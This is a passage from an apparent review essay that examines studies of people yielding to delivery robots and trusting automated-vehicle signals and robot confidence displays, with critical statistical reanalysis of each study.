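People can have several of these reasons at once, and none of the studies described here ran all four tests. Someone who over-trusts a robot to notice people and stop will walk straight in front of it, so giving way on a pavement may be a sign of low trust. People who give way because they wrongly believe the robot is in a hurry are rarely over-relying on it, because hardly any bystander can look up its delivery schedule.

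### A race for the lift

In *A Robot Jumping the Queue* (Babel, Welsch and colleagues, 2024), 335 online participants watched videos filmed from the viewpoint of someone in a hurry, carrying heavy bags, in a high-rise building. The small lift had room for either them or a humanoid delivery robot. Participants learned what each choice would mean in two practice rounds. If the robot went first, they had to wait at the screen for 30 seconds before the study continued.

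Before each of the two main rounds, participants read a short text that described the robot either as submissive and giving priority to humans, or as dominant and not always doing so. In the first round, the robot drove up to the lift and made no request. In the second, it either appealed politely ("Would you please let me go first?") or gave a command ("Let me go first!"). Both versions added that it urgently had to deliver food before it got cold. After participants chose who should go first, a video showed the robot either entering the lift or waiting for the next one, regardless of their choice.

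The researchers excluded robots that were described as dominant but then waited, which left six groups of about 56 people. The last two columns of the table give the share who said they would let the robot go first.

| Description | Request | Robot's move | Without a request | With the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submissive | Appeal | Waits | 38% | 68% |
| Submissive | Appeal | Goes first | 34% | 62% |
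| Submissive | Command | Waits | 34% | 50% |
| Submissive | Command | Goes first | 34% | 56% |
| Dominant | Appeal | Goes first | 48% | 83% |
| Dominant | Command | Goes first | 40% | 65% |

These are stated intentions in an online study, so they do not show how often people at a real lift would stand back. Waiting 30 seconds at home is less of a burden than waiting in a hallway with heavy bags, and 23% of participants said they had felt little or no time pressure. But a real robot standing in front of the doors might be harder to refuse than one in a video.

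The robot's request seems to have made the biggest difference. On average across the six groups, the share who would let the robot go first rose from 38% in the silent round to 64% in the round with the request. The increase was statistically significant in every group except the one with a submissive robot that gave a command and then waited. But the request always came in the second round, and no group had two silent rounds, so some of the increase may have come from repetition. The robot also gave a reason, that the food would get cold, and participants may have responded to that more than to being asked.

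Babel and colleagues conclude that people's expectations of the robot mattered more than how it phrased its request, but the percentages do not clearly support this. Averaged across groups, 74% gave way to the robot described as dominant and 59% to the one described as submissive, a gap of 15 percentage points. Similarly, 71% gave way after the appeal and 57% after the command, a gap of 14 points. The researchers found no significant effect of wording on participants' choices, but they tested three pairs of groups separately. If the groups were of equal size, a combined gap of at least 14 points would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

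Babel and colleagues also asked participants to imagine a human courier behaving exactly as the robot had. In three of the groups, significantly more people would have given way to the human than to the robot (86% against 68%, 76% against 56%, and 72% against 50%). Participants were about as willing to give way to the human whether or not the human asked. An imagined courier is a weak comparison for a robot on video, but the results suggest that people give way to robots partly out of ordinary courtesy, though they show robots less of it than they would show a person.

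The results offer little support for the idea that people were submitting to the robot, because a command should then have worked better than an appeal, and it worked worse. More participants gave way when the robot was described as dominant, but their expectations could explain this. Those who had read that it was dominant put the chance that it would go first at 75% on average, compared with 30% for those who had read that it was submissive. Someone who expects the robot to take the lift first anyway loses less time by letting it. Giving way means a 30-second wait. If insisting on going first would succeed only 25% of the time, giving way adds an average of 7.5 seconds to the expected wait, compared with 21 seconds if insisting would succeed 70% of the time.

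The story did not establish whether the food was really getting cold, and participants had no way to find out, so it is impossible to tell whether those who believed the robot over-trusted it.

### Politeness, appearance and repetition

Commands made participants like the robot less, trust it less and feel more reactance, though their choices do not show these effects. When the robot was described as submissive and then waited, even a polite appeal provoked more reactance than silence. Reactance was highest in the group that expected a submissive robot, heard a command and then watched the robot go first. Among participants who had expected a submissive robot but saw it enter the lift, those who had wanted to go first reported about twice as much reactance as those who had been willing to wait.

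The effect of a command may depend on what the robot looks like. An earlier lift study (2022) compared humanoid and mechanical-looking robots. According to Babel and colleagues' summary, a polite appeal was effective and people found it acceptable. They found a command rude, but it still worked for the mechanical-looking robot, though not for the humanoid. One possible reason is that people do not take "let me go first" personally from a mechanical-looking robot, much as they do not take "stand clear of the doors" personally from a train.

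The setting matters too. *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots* (Babel, Kraus and Baumann, 2021) tested fifteen ways for a robot to get people to make room for it to clean, with 61 online participants imagining a train station and 93 imagining their home. The methods ranged from humour and thanks to annoyance and threats. Friendly or neutral methods generally worked better than hostile ones, and threats and commands sometimes provoked reactance and fear. In the station, politeness and trust predicted how acceptable people found the robot's behaviour, but the balance of power they perceived between themselves and the robot predicted whether they complied. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to evidence of submission, but the evidence is weak because deciding to give way to a robot may itself make people see it as more powerful.

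Some of the same researchers used virtual reality to observe whether people would actually move for a robot. Wearing headsets, 57 people, mostly psychology students, had to sort dishes in a virtual kitchen before guests arrived. A humanoid robot came in and said it would like to continue cleaning there. In most conditions, it then asked the participant to step aside and, if that failed, tried a second kind of request ten seconds later. About 40% to 60% complied. The different combinations of appeals, commands and promises of a clean floor made no significant difference, but with only seven to nine people per group, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect.

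In interviews afterwards, 61% of participants thought their own task was more important than the robot's, 12% thought the robot's was, and 21% thought they were equal. Since around half gave way, some must have stepped aside for a job they considered less important than their own. One participant explained that the robot seemed determined and would otherwise have gone on bothering her for several more minutes. People give in to persistent children for the same reason, so giving way to a robot does not necessarily mean regarding it as an authority.

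Compliance fell in the second round for nearly every kind of request, and many participants who had hesitated the first time no longer did. Repetition had a more favourable effect in a longer online study, in which 103 people met a household robot six times over two sessions. The most effective approach was to play down the size of the favour and then thank people who granted it, and people found the robot that did this more trustworthy over time. Only this approach led people to say they would give way to the robot about as often as to a member of their household, which is roughly what good manners would produce by the test for courtesy.

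The virtual kitchen study considers compliance of 90% to 100% undesirable for a household robot when there is no emergency. It suggests about 70% as a benchmark because that is how often people agreed to polite requests from other people in earlier experiments. The benchmark is rough, since how often people should agree depends on what the robot is asking for.

### Crossing a robot's path

Giving way to a moving robot can prevent a collision, whereas giving way at a lift only means waiting. In *How do walkers avoid a mobile robot crossing their way?*, Vassallo, Olivier and colleagues (2016) asked seven volunteers to walk across a gymnasium 40 times each. In 36 of each volunteer's 40 trials, a 25-kilogram robot drove across their route at about walking speed. It made no request and never changed its speed or direction to avoid them. The researchers tracked the walkers' movements and calculated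 at the start of each encounter whether the walker or the robot would reach the crossing point first if neither changed course.

The results cover 243 crossings. The robot was on course to pass first in 69 of them, and it always did. The walker was on course to pass first in the other 174, but gave way in 70 of them. In total, walkers let the robot go first in 139 crossings, or 57%. In some of the 174, the walker was so far ahead that they had no need to adjust. Excluding these, walkers gave way in 70 of about 111 crossings.

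Vassallo and colleagues consider these reversals inefficient, because a walker who switches from crossing first to crossing second has to make a larger adjustment. They attribute the reversals to a sense of danger, since walkers did not know how the robot was controlled, had little experience of such machines, and could see that a heavy metal object might hurt their legs. In earlier experiments with two people, both walkers adjusted, and researchers could predict who would cross first with 95% confidence when the walkers were still 2.5 metres from the crossing point.

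The phrase "likely to pass first" makes the walkers sound more deferential than they were. At the start of the 70 reversals, the median predicted distance between the centres of the walker and the robot at their closest approach was about 30 centimetres. The robot was about 45 centimetres wide, so many of these walkers would have hit or brushed against it if they had carried on. They had to speed up or let it pass, and after a few crossings they had good reason to think it would not slow down for them.

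The volunteers' behaviour looks like well-founded caution. They gave way without being asked, to a machine that would have kept going, and nothing suggests that they overestimated it. They had also heard beforehand that an "obstacle" might cross their path, a word that encourages people to go round something rather than negotiate with it. The exact percentage means little because all 243 crossings came from the same seven people.

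### Robots on the pavement

*Is Robot Labor Labor?* (Cheon and Shin, 2026) is the fullest account of people giving way to robots in everyday life. It describes more than 120 hours of fieldwork over two weeks in two districts of Seoul, a busy business district and a quieter area with homes, shops and offices. Cheon and Shin walked alongside commercial delivery robots and spoke to shop staff, couriers, sanitation workers and others who regularly shared the pavement with the robots.

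Pedestrians typically stepped aside, slowed down or changed direction when a robot approached, while the robot kept to its course. Another paper from the same fieldwork, *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, adds that the robots rarely moved first to avoid people. If someone was in the way, a robot would honk like a car or play a message in a polite female voice, saying that it was delivering and asking to pass. Cheon and Shin call this pattern "robot privilege", an unspoken expectation that people, not robots, will yield.

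The robots silently went round dogs, signs, delivery boxes and other robots, and used their horns and voices almost only on people. One robot honked repeatedly at a person handing out leaflets who was absorbed in a phone. In another encounter, a robot quietly went round a barking dog.

There is a reasonable case for this design because people, unlike boxes, can respond to a voice. Detours around people are also riskier, since a person may step the same way the robot steers. But the silent detours show that the robots could go round at least some obstacles. When a robot honked at a person on a pavement with enough room to pass, it could probably have gone round instead of prompting the person to move.

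Cheon and Shin did not count how many people gave way and how many did not, so their fieldwork provides no yielding rate. Researchers who follow a robot may also be more likely to notice people who dodge it than people who pass at a distance. Without a comparison, such as a courier pushing a trolley of the same size, it is hard to tell how much of the yielding is specific to robots.

People's words and behavior also suggest that few of them saw the robots as authorities. They touched the robots freely, played with their antennas and sometimes opened the food compartments of parked ones. In the quieter district, some blocked the robots for fun. Passers-by tended to call them "cute", but people who worked near them every day used the Korean word *giteukhada*, which means roughly "admirable". Older people often use it to praise a child for completing an errand. One cargo driver moved his cart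 aside at lunchtime, when two robots usually came past together, which seems more like accommodating a junior colleague than obeying a superior.

In the business district, giving way was often less deliberate. The robots were only about 70 centimetres tall, and hurrying office workers, many looking at their phones, nearly walked into them before dodging at the last moment. These workers were avoiding a fall and may not have noticed any claim to priority.

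Marohn (2025), in *Navigating Shared Space*, recorded only 25 encounters between pedestrians and delivery robots in West Hollywood, California. Eleven pedestrians veered (five of them by less than a metre), five stopped or slowed down, and nine did not noticeably react. Detours tended to be larger where the pavement was narrow. Marohn also says that 64% had "neutral" reactions and made no significant adjustment. This does not fit the other figures, in which 16 of 25, also 64%, changed how they were walking. Even if the five small detours count as neutral, the total is only 56%.

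With 25 encounters, the true share of people who would adjust could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 80%, even if these pedestrians were typical. A pedestrian who moves half a metre to the left has not necessarily yielded, since two people who meet on a pavement both tend to move aside. Marohn's figures do not show how much the robots adjusted, or how the same pedestrians behaved towards other people.

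Babel, Kraus and Baumann describe an experiment by other researchers in which a small robot used only its movements to claim right of way at a door. People let it go first in about half the encounters, and some said they would have preferred it to ask. Together with the gymnasium results, this suggests that the findings from Seoul may not hold everywhere.

### Believing that robots should wait, and moving anyway

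People generally say that robots should give way to humans. Babel and colleagues cite earlier research in which most people expected service robots to be submissive, and in their own study only about a third would let a silent, supposedly submissive robot take the lift first. In *Perceived Appropriateness*, a dissertation on robot navigation, Zhou (2025) reports that people strongly prefer a robot that has behaved inappropriately in a narrow space to move aside and stop, whatever it did wrong. Yet pedestrians in Seoul routinely stepped aside for robots that neither moved aside nor stopped.

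These findings are less contradictory than they look, because what people think a robot should do is different from what they expect it to do. Let *q* be the probability that the robot will keep going, *K* the cost of a bump or a stand-off if neither gives way, and *c* the cost of stepping aside. A pedestrian who cares only about their own time and comfort should step aside when

*q* × *K* > *c*.

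If stepping aside takes one second and a stand-off would take twenty, it makes sense to step aside whenever there is more than a 5% chance that the robot will not move. In Seoul, where the robots rarely moved first, the chance was presumably much higher. A pedestrian could be convinced that the robot should wait and still step aside, just as people who believe cars should stop for them do not walk out in front of one that is not slowing down.

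At the lift, unlike on the pavement, people had little selfish reason to let the robot go first, and most did not. There was no risk of a collision in the video, giving way meant waiting 30 seconds, and a robot described as submissive would probably wait. A stated preference for submissive robots therefore predicts behaviour better at a lift than on a pavement.

The inequality also shows how the habit can sustain itself. People who always step aside early never find out whether the robot would have stopped, so their estimate of *q* stays high even if the company has since improved the software. A company whose robot never gives way can get a clear path for it without persuading anyone that the robot deserves priority, so it would be a mistake to report how often people yield as a measure of public acceptance.

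This argument depends on people weighing the costs, at least roughly, and some surely step aside without thinking. But it still explains why people give way in some places and not others, and it doesn't require them to trust robots too much.

### Who bears the cost

Stepping aside for a robot takes most people little effort, but it is harder for someone who walks with a frame, uses a wheelchair or is pushing a pram, particularly where parked bicycles have already narrowed the pavement. A deaf pedestrian may not hear the horn, and a blind one may hear it without knowing which way the robot is heading. Cheon and Shin observe that robots depend on people who are quick enough to move, alert enough to notice them or deferential enough to yield in order to travel smoothly. Babel and colleagues raise a similar concern about lifts, where an older person or someone who cannot stand for long may need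 the next ride more than the robot does.

Average delays can hide how unevenly the burden of giving way falls on pedestrians. Suppose a robot makes 200 people step aside in a day, and each loses one second. They lose 200 seconds in total, whereas the robot would lose ten minutes if it stopped for three seconds for each of them. On those numbers, it seems efficient for people to give way. But one of them might use a wheelchair and have to reverse to the nearest dropped kerb, which takes a minute and may put them in the road. That person loses as much time as 60 of the others combined, and takes on a risk that the calculation leaves out. Most of the benefit of the robot's saved time goes to the delivery company and its customers.

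There is also a case for giving some robots priority. Babel and colleagues point out that a robot that always waits may be too slow to be useful, which could matter a great deal if it is carrying urgent medication. They suggest that people may need to see service robots less as servants and more as equals, or as stand-ins for the people they serve. The argument is strongest when a patient is waiting for the delivery and much weaker for a lunch order, especially when the person at the lift also has somewhere to be.

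Bystanders cannot easily tell urgent deliveries from routine ones, because a robot can announce that its delivery is urgent on every trip. If it does, the announcement doesn't help people identify the urgent trips, and those who believe it each time will sometimes trust it too much. Restricting such announcements to deliveries that meet a published standard, and checking the robots' records, would give bystanders a better reason to believe them.

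Cheon and Shin propose that designers replace robots that demand right of way with robots that adjust to pedestrians as pedestrians adjust to them. They also propose that cities assess how deployments affect people who already have difficulty using the pavement. Babel and colleagues say a person should always be able to refuse a robot's request without fear of consequences such as shame. Both proposals support making robots stop by default on narrow pavements, because a robot cannot reliably detect who has a bad knee or who has not heard it.

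## Vehicle displays that tell pedestrians it is safe to cross

The delivery robots in Seoul asked people to let them pass. Some automated vehicles instead signal that a pedestrian can go first. A car without a driver has nobody to nod or wave, so designers have tried external displays. These are lights, symbols or text on the outside of a vehicle or robot that show people nearby what it will do.

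These displays allow an unusually clear test of over-trust. If a car signals that it is yielding but keeps coming at full speed, stepping in front of it is plainly a mistake, whereas in the staged fire it was unclear whether following the robot was one. The car's motion is also evidence against the signal. Researchers can get a baseline by counting how often the same people step in front of a car that gives no signal and does not stop. In virtual reality, they can run these tests without any risk of a car hitting participants.

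### Two experiments with a false signal

Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019), in *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*, had 18 people walk along a pavement in virtual reality until a waste container forced them into the road. A driverless car then appeared 39 metres away, travelling at 30 km/h. A green figure on its front meant that it would stop, and a yellow hand meant that it would not. The participants, who had been told what both symbols meant, each did this 12 times. The display was always right for nine of them, while for the other nine it was right eight times and then wrong on the ninth run.

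None of the nine stepped out on that run, but only four or five of them faced the dangerous error, a green figure on a car that did not stop. The others saw a yellow hand on a car that did stop, and said they waited because of the hand.

Ratings of safety, trust in the display and confidence in the car fell sharply on the ninth run and recovered on the tenth. Holländer and colleagues also attribute statistically significant differences between the two groups in perceived safety and confidence to the malfunction. But the group that saw the malfunction gave higher ratings over all 12 runs (for safety, an average of 4.31 out of 5 against 3.88), so the drop on the ninth run is much better evidence of the malfunction's effect. Afterwards, seven of the nine said the car had behaved as they expected. The researchers suspect over-trust, though some people may have been judging the session as a whole.

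In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020) ran a larger experiment in a room-sized simulator where people could walk freely and see their own bodies. A car came round a bend at 48 km/h and used a pulsing band of white light to signal that it was yielding. The consent form told the 60 participants that the car was yielding if the light was on, and might or might not yield if it was off.

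Before the first failure, each participant met the car 36 times. It yielded with the light on 18 times, yielded without the light six times, and drove on without the light 12 times. On the 37th trial, the light came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car did not slow down. Of the 53 people whose results the researchers kept, 19 (36%) were in the road when it passed.

The same 53 people had been in the road in only four of the 636 earlier trials in which the car drove past without a light, so there is little doubt that the light led them to step out. The baseline is slightly too low because the researchers excluded seven people who had repeatedly walked out in front of cars that weren't stopping, but they report generally the same results with those people included.

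Trust fell to about 2 on a ten-point scale during the failure and recovered almost immediately, though not always completely. The light worked reliably for 12 more trials and then failed again, when five of the 53 participants were in the road.

| | Holländer and colleagues | Kaleefathullah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People shown a false "safe to cross" signal | 4 or 5 | 53 |
| Correct "safe to cross" signals before it | About 4 each | 18 each |
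| People who stepped out or were in the road | 0 | 19 |
| Same, at a second failure | Not tested | 5 |
| Trust afterwards | Recovered by the next run | Recovered quickly, but stayed lower in one group |

The two results are compatible. If 36% of people would step out, there is still an 11% to 17% chance that nobody in a group of four or five would. Holländer's participants had also seen far fewer correct signals, so they had less reason to rely on the display.

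### What the pedestrians could see

Accepting an error counts as over-reliance only if a reasonable check would have exposed it. In the simulator, the car would have reached the participant 2.8 seconds after the light came on. How soon the participant could tell from the car's motion that the light was wrong depended on what they were used to.

For 25 of the 53, the light had always come on one second after the car began to brake, so when it came on during the failure, the car should already have been slowing, but it was not. For the other 28, the light had always come on one second before braking, so a car still at full speed looked normal at first. They had to wait another second or so to see that something was wrong, and by then the car was very close.

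Kaleefathullah and colleagues expected the early light to cause more errors, but the groups barely differed at the first failure, when nine of the 25 people in one group and ten of the 28 in the other were in the road. At the second failure, all five people in the road were from the group used to the late light. The researchers speculate that people used to the early light had learned to pause and check whether the car was slowing, because they could do so and still cross early. That group did enter the road later after the first failure than before it.

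The late-light group provides the clearer evidence of over-reliance, because the car's motion contradicted the signal from the start. It is also evidence that delaying the light until the car is braking would not solve the problem. A late light is more likely to be correct, but people who have learned that it means "safe" may still follow it without looking at the car.

A display can mislead a pedestrian even when it is working correctly. Kaleefathullah and colleagues point out that a car might signal that it is yielding to somebody further down the road. A pedestrian who assumed the signal was meant for them could be hit.

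### Statements and instructions

A display can state what the vehicle is doing ("Braking") or tell the pedestrian what to do ("Walk"). In *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two on a virtual street where 45 people had to cross two lanes of automated cars. In every trial, the cars in only one lane yielded. The displays never malfunctioned, but a "Walk" sign on a yielding car in the far lane could encourage someone to step in front of a non-yielding car in the near lane.

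Instructions such as "Walk" misled people more often than statements such as "Braking" did, mostly when they came from yielding cars in the lane the person was not yet dealing with. This is probably because "Walk" sounds like a judgement about the whole street rather than a description of one car. Yet participants rated the instructions as more useful and satisfying.

The measure of who was misled is debatable. Ye and colleagues counted people as misled if they spent less time both looking at the relevant cars and waiting than was normal on trials without the potentially misleading signal. But one purpose of a display is to let people look and wait less, and some of the people counted as misled may have found a safe gap quickly. The result is therefore better evidence that people hurried than that they crossed dangerously.

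Even helpful displays may work less well on busier streets, judging by how long people waited to cross. With no displays, the average wait was 11.7 seconds. When only the cars in the near lane had displays, it fell to 8.9 seconds with statements and 7.6 with instructions. When the cars in both lanes had them, it rose to between 13.4 and 15.0 seconds, perhaps because people had to work out which message applied to them.

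Liu, Hirayama and Watanabe (2021), in *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian–Automated Driving Vehicle Interaction*, chose to display a statement rather than an instruction, partly because of who might be liable if a car tells someone to cross. Their car displayed the Japanese for "not moving" once it had stopped. Statements can also be ambiguous, and the researchers note that a pedestrian might think this one meant the car had broken down.

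### A warning that people took for reassurance

A display can also tell people not to cross. This seems safer, because a pedestrian who obeys a false warning loses only a few seconds, but people have to recognise the signal as a warning. Chen, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicle Visual Signals for Pedestrians*, tested several lights on a real automated car at the University of Waterloo in Canada. On a closed track, the car approached an imaginary crosswalk at 40 km/h. Participants stood well back from its lane and used arm signals to show whether they would cross. Steady turquoise meant the car would stop, and steady amber meant it would not.

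Before the trials, about half of the participants had ridden in the car while it drove itself round the track. The others understood the amber light and complied with it, but those who had ridden in the car wrongly assumed that both colours meant it had seen them and would stop. Chen and colleagues do not report how many made this mistake.

The ride seems to have changed people's view of the car itself as well as the light. The nine riders were willing to take more risk than the ten non-riders even when the car displayed no signal. They had seen it drive competently and may have inferred that it would also stop for them. That inference would be over-trust, because driving round a track is no evidence that a car will stop at a particular crosswalk. However, the groups were small and the analysis treats repeated decisions by the same person as independent, so the difference is less certain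 than it looks.

A steady amber light was also a poor warning. In a separate test, 17 participants disagreed about what it meant until they had two minutes of training. Without being told, they took fast blinking or outward-moving lights as a reason not to cross. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend against using steady lights to deter people from crossing.

### Showing the car's confidence

Displaying how confident the car is might keep people from treating its signal as certain. *Uncertainty on Display* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 26 people in virtual reality. A driverless car approached at night, braked and projected a green zebra crossing onto the road. In two of the four conditions, a screen on its front read "Pedestrian Detected" with a confidence of 90% or 20%. In the other two, the car expressed its confidence through movement instead. It slowed, sped up and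 slowed again before stopping, and its speed changed more abruptly when confidence was low.

In the high-confidence conditions, people rated the car as more certain, felt safer and trusted it more. But on average, a car that braked smoothly and displayed a number seemed more certain than one that moved hesitantly, even when the number was only 20%. Luo and colleagues think the smooth braking may explain this. If so, people were paying attention to the motion as well as the number.

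Many participants did not understand the number, which the researchers had not explained beforehand. Four thought it was the car's battery level, seven took it as confidence or certainty, and six took it as how accurately the car had detected them.

The experiment did not measure whether the displayed percentage affected people's decisions to cross or when they crossed, although one participant said they would cross at 90% and wait at 20%. The car stopped every time and was equally safe in all four conditions, so the lower trust at 20% cannot be called better calibrated.

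Even a well-understood 90% would be of little use to a pedestrian. If it meant a one-in-ten chance that the car would not stop, nobody should step out in front of it. Another participant said that even 95% felt insecure, which is a sensible response to the number. A figure high enough to justify crossing would have so many nines that people could hardly be expected to read it from the kerb. (Confidence displays for operators, who have more time to read them, are a separate matter.)

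### Explaining the display beforehand

Liu and colleagues tested whether it helps to explain a display to people before they meet it. In an underground car park, 32 people crossed in front of a real car travelling at about 4 km/h. They met the car five times in each of four situations: with a visible driver who waved them across, with no visible driver or display, with the "not moving" display, and with the same display after the researchers had explained it. In the last three, participants believed the car was automated, but a hidden driver controlled it. The researchers explained when the message would appear and that it would blink twice before the car moved off.

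When the car had no visible driver or display, people strongly agreed in only 22.5% of trials that its intention was easy to understand. This rose to 54.4% with the display and 66.3% after the explanation. The explanation also made people feel more relieved when crossing, and their trust was no longer significantly lower than with a human driver.

The explanation always came last, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. A more serious limitation is that the display never failed. The experiment shows that people understood and trusted a reliable display, but it did not test whether they would notice an unreliable one. Participants in the simulator had also been told what the light meant, and over a third of them relied on it and stepped into the road when it was wrong.

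Kaleefathullah and colleagues suggest teaching pedestrians that a yielding signal may be meant for somebody else. In Skitka's flight experiment, students who had learned about automation errors followed fewer wrong recommendations, which gives some support for this kind of warning. The obvious test would be to explain the display to all participants, tell only half of them that it can fail, and then make it fail.

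### Should motion outrank the display?

When a display indicates that it is safe to cross but the car's motion suggests otherwise, pedestrians should go by the motion. Suppose it takes three seconds to see whether a car is slowing, and that this always exposes a false signal. Even if a pedestrian who was hit lost only one day, or 86,400 seconds, the checking threshold would be one error in 28,800 crossings, and waiting would be worthwhile if the display was wrong more often than that. Being hit usually causes a much greater loss, so the display would have to be far more reliable to justify crossing without checking.

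This complicates the case for displays that light up before the car brakes. Their main advantage is that people can start crossing sooner, as they did in the simulator. But people who save time by setting off before the car slows are also taking a risk, because they are relying on the signal alone.

A warning is different because it can contain information that the car's motion does not. A stationary car looks the same whether it is about to wait another minute or set off, so it would be wrong to give its motion more weight than the warning. On the track in Canada, Chen and colleagues had the car stand for 20 seconds and then drive away. Without a warning, participants were willing to cross until 18.8 seconds on average, about a second before the car moved. When a warning light came on after ten seconds, that average fell to 14.8 seconds if the light was steady amber and 15.8 seconds if it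 blinked.

A better rule is to cross only when neither the display nor the vehicle's motion gives a reason to wait. All nine of Holländer's participants who saw a mismatch between the two behaved this way, including those who stayed on the pavement when a stopped car showed a yellow hand. Designers can make the rule easier to follow by using displays mainly for warnings. *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a red crosswalk projected onto the road to make people more vigilant, and recommends that displays complement the vehicle movements pedestrians already rely on.

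### From virtual streets to real pavements

It is unclear how many people would follow a false signal on a real street. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (Tran, Parker and Tomitsch, 2021) reports that people are more inclined to take risks when they cannot be hurt, and that they accept smaller gaps in virtual traffic. Both effects would make the 36% figure too high. The review also found that 29 of 31 virtual-reality experiments had one pedestrian deal with one vehicle at a time, whereas real pedestrians often have to watch several vehicles and may follow other people across.

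On a real street, many people may not look at the display, in which case it can neither mislead nor help them. Chen and colleagues drove their car, with its driver hidden behind tinted glass, past a campus crosswalk 24 times. Only 14 of 52 pedestrians looked directly at the car when its signals were off, and 31 of 114 when they were on, or about 27% in both cases. Of the eight people who answered questions after seeing the car with its signals on, four remembered the lights, and none of those four knew how to respond to them.

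In the simulator, by contrast, the researchers had explained what the light meant and had made it brighter after people in pilot tests overlooked it. Their result is therefore more relevant to a future in which pedestrians are familiar with such lights than to a first encounter. In that future, people might have seen thousands of correct signals instead of 18, and could be more inclined to step out without checking.

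The motion of slow delivery robots may be harder to read than that of cars. The car in the simulator slowed by 8 to 11 km/h per second when braking, which is more than the total speed of a robot moving at walking pace. In *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction in Shared Spaces* (2025), some participants who saw vehicles without displays mistook yielding for a malfunction. Projecting each vehicle's intended path onto the ground increased trust, but nine participants struggled to interpret the projections quickly when the vehicles changed what they were doing.

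The stakes are also usually lower. If a bump from a robot causes ten minutes of pain and annoyance, and checking its motion takes three seconds, the check is worthwhile only if the display is wrong more than once in 200 encounters. An agile adult could reasonably rely on a display with a lower error rate, but someone who might fall and break a hip could not, and the robot would show both of them the same display.

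Confidence figures may matter less on delivery robots. Luo and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Cumbal and colleagues in which displaying a delivery robot's confidence made it seem more predictable but had no significant effect on most other measures. Neither that study nor the experiments with cars shows how often people would walk in front of a delivery robot that falsely signalled it was giving way. Researchers could test this fairly safely with a real robot, because it could be light, padded and slow enough to stop before it touched anyone.

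## Displays of confidence, uncertainty and reasons

A pedestrian may have only a second or two to read a display on a car. An operator at a screen usually has longer, so designers can show how confident a robot is, how well it is working, or the reasons for its recommendations. They hope this will help operators tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

A display can improve people's results without doing that. Suppose a share *r* of a robot's recommendations are right, and that accepting a right one or rejecting a wrong one counts as a correct decision. If a new display makes people accept an extra share *Δ* of all recommendations, whether right or wrong, the share of correct decisions changes by

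*Δ* × (2*r* − 1).

When 75% of recommendations are right, accepting ten percentage points more of them raises accuracy by five points, even though people judge the recommendations no better and accept more wrong ones. Higher accuracy alone therefore does not show that a display helped people tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

### Confidence in each recommendation

The simplest way to display confidence is to put a number beside each recommendation. If a rescue robot marks one possible victim as 95% certain and another as 60%, an operator who has time to inspect only one picture can use the numbers to choose. But if operators use the number to decide whether to check a recommendation at all, it has to match how often the robot is right.

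Suppose a robot recommends routes through a damaged building and labels many of them "90% sure". Checking a route on the map takes the operator 60 seconds and catches four in five bad routes, and a bad route wastes 500 seconds. By the checking threshold, a check is worthwhile if more than 15% of the routes with this label are bad. If the label is accurate, only 10% are bad and a check saves 40 seconds on average, less than the 60 it takes, so the operator should accept the route without checking.

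Now suppose that routes labelled "90% sure" are right only 70% of the time. A check then saves 120 seconds on average and takes 60. Over 100 such routes, an operator who believes the label and checks none of them loses 15,000 seconds to bad routes. Checking them all would take 6,000 seconds and miss six bad routes, which would waste another 3,000, for a total of 9,000.

The operator in this example made a sensible decision based on a false number, and would have trouble discovering the error. Even if the true rate is 70%, a set of ten routes will include at least nine that turn out well about one time in seven. The robot's developers are in a better position to find the problem. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, say that developers should check confidence estimates against observed accuracy, and they apply the same idea to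 physical safety. If a robot predicts a minimum safety margin that should hold 95% of the time, the actual margin should fall below it in no more than 5% of test runs.

A confidence display can be accurate on average and still not help an operator decide which recommendations to check. If a robot is right 70% of the time and displays "70%" beside every route, the operator has no reason to check one route rather than another. A robot whose "90%" routes are right 70% of the time and whose "60%" routes are right 40% of the time is overconfident at both levels, but its numbers still show the operator which routes are more likely to be wrong.

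Some evidence suggests that confidence displays can help people distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments that achieved this by telling people how likely the advice was to be correct or how uncertain the system was about a particular case. These are among the few displays that give people direct evidence about whether to accept a recommendation. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), a summary of two studies, reports that adding uncertainty to a display did not further increase operators' trust. A display of uncertainty should sometimes reduce trust, so this result does not mean the display failed.

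### Health and reliability indicators

A health indicator shows the condition of the robot rather than the quality of a single recommendation. Ramesh, Englund and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Health Indicator*, borrowed the idea from video games. Eight people guided a simulated wheeled robot through two arenas resembling disaster sites, with obstacles, rough ground and artificial noise in the robot's laser sensor. They could let the robot drive itself between waypoints or take over with a joystick. In one arena, the screen also had a bar that faded from green through amber to red as these problems degraded the robot's performance. Throughout, participants also judged whether pairs of three-dimensional objects on another screen were the same.

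When the robot was in poor health, the same participants controlled it manually 64.6% of the time with the bar and 45.2% without it. The published averages imply that they took over a healthy robot about equally often, roughly 24% of the time with the bar and 21% without. The bar therefore seems to have helped them choose when to take over, at least by its own definition of poor health, but it did not help them finish sooner.

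The bar also seems to have interfered with the second task. Accuracy on that task fell from 94.6% to 90.1%, although participants did not report a higher workload. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the bar gave them one more thing to look at. The researchers had told participants to put the robot first, so a slightly worse score on an object puzzle may be acceptable. The drop would matter more if the second task were supervising another robot.

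These results are preliminary. Only a few of the 13 comparisons were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or more such results about one time in seven. The conditions with and without the bar also used different arenas, which may explain some of the differences.

Participants did not always understand the bar or agree with it. Before the researchers explained it, one person thought the number on it was a timer. Some pedestrians similarly mistook a car's confidence figure for its battery level. Three participants felt that the bar's colours sometimes did not match the robot's state. One said that red and green made it clear whether to take over, but amber did not.

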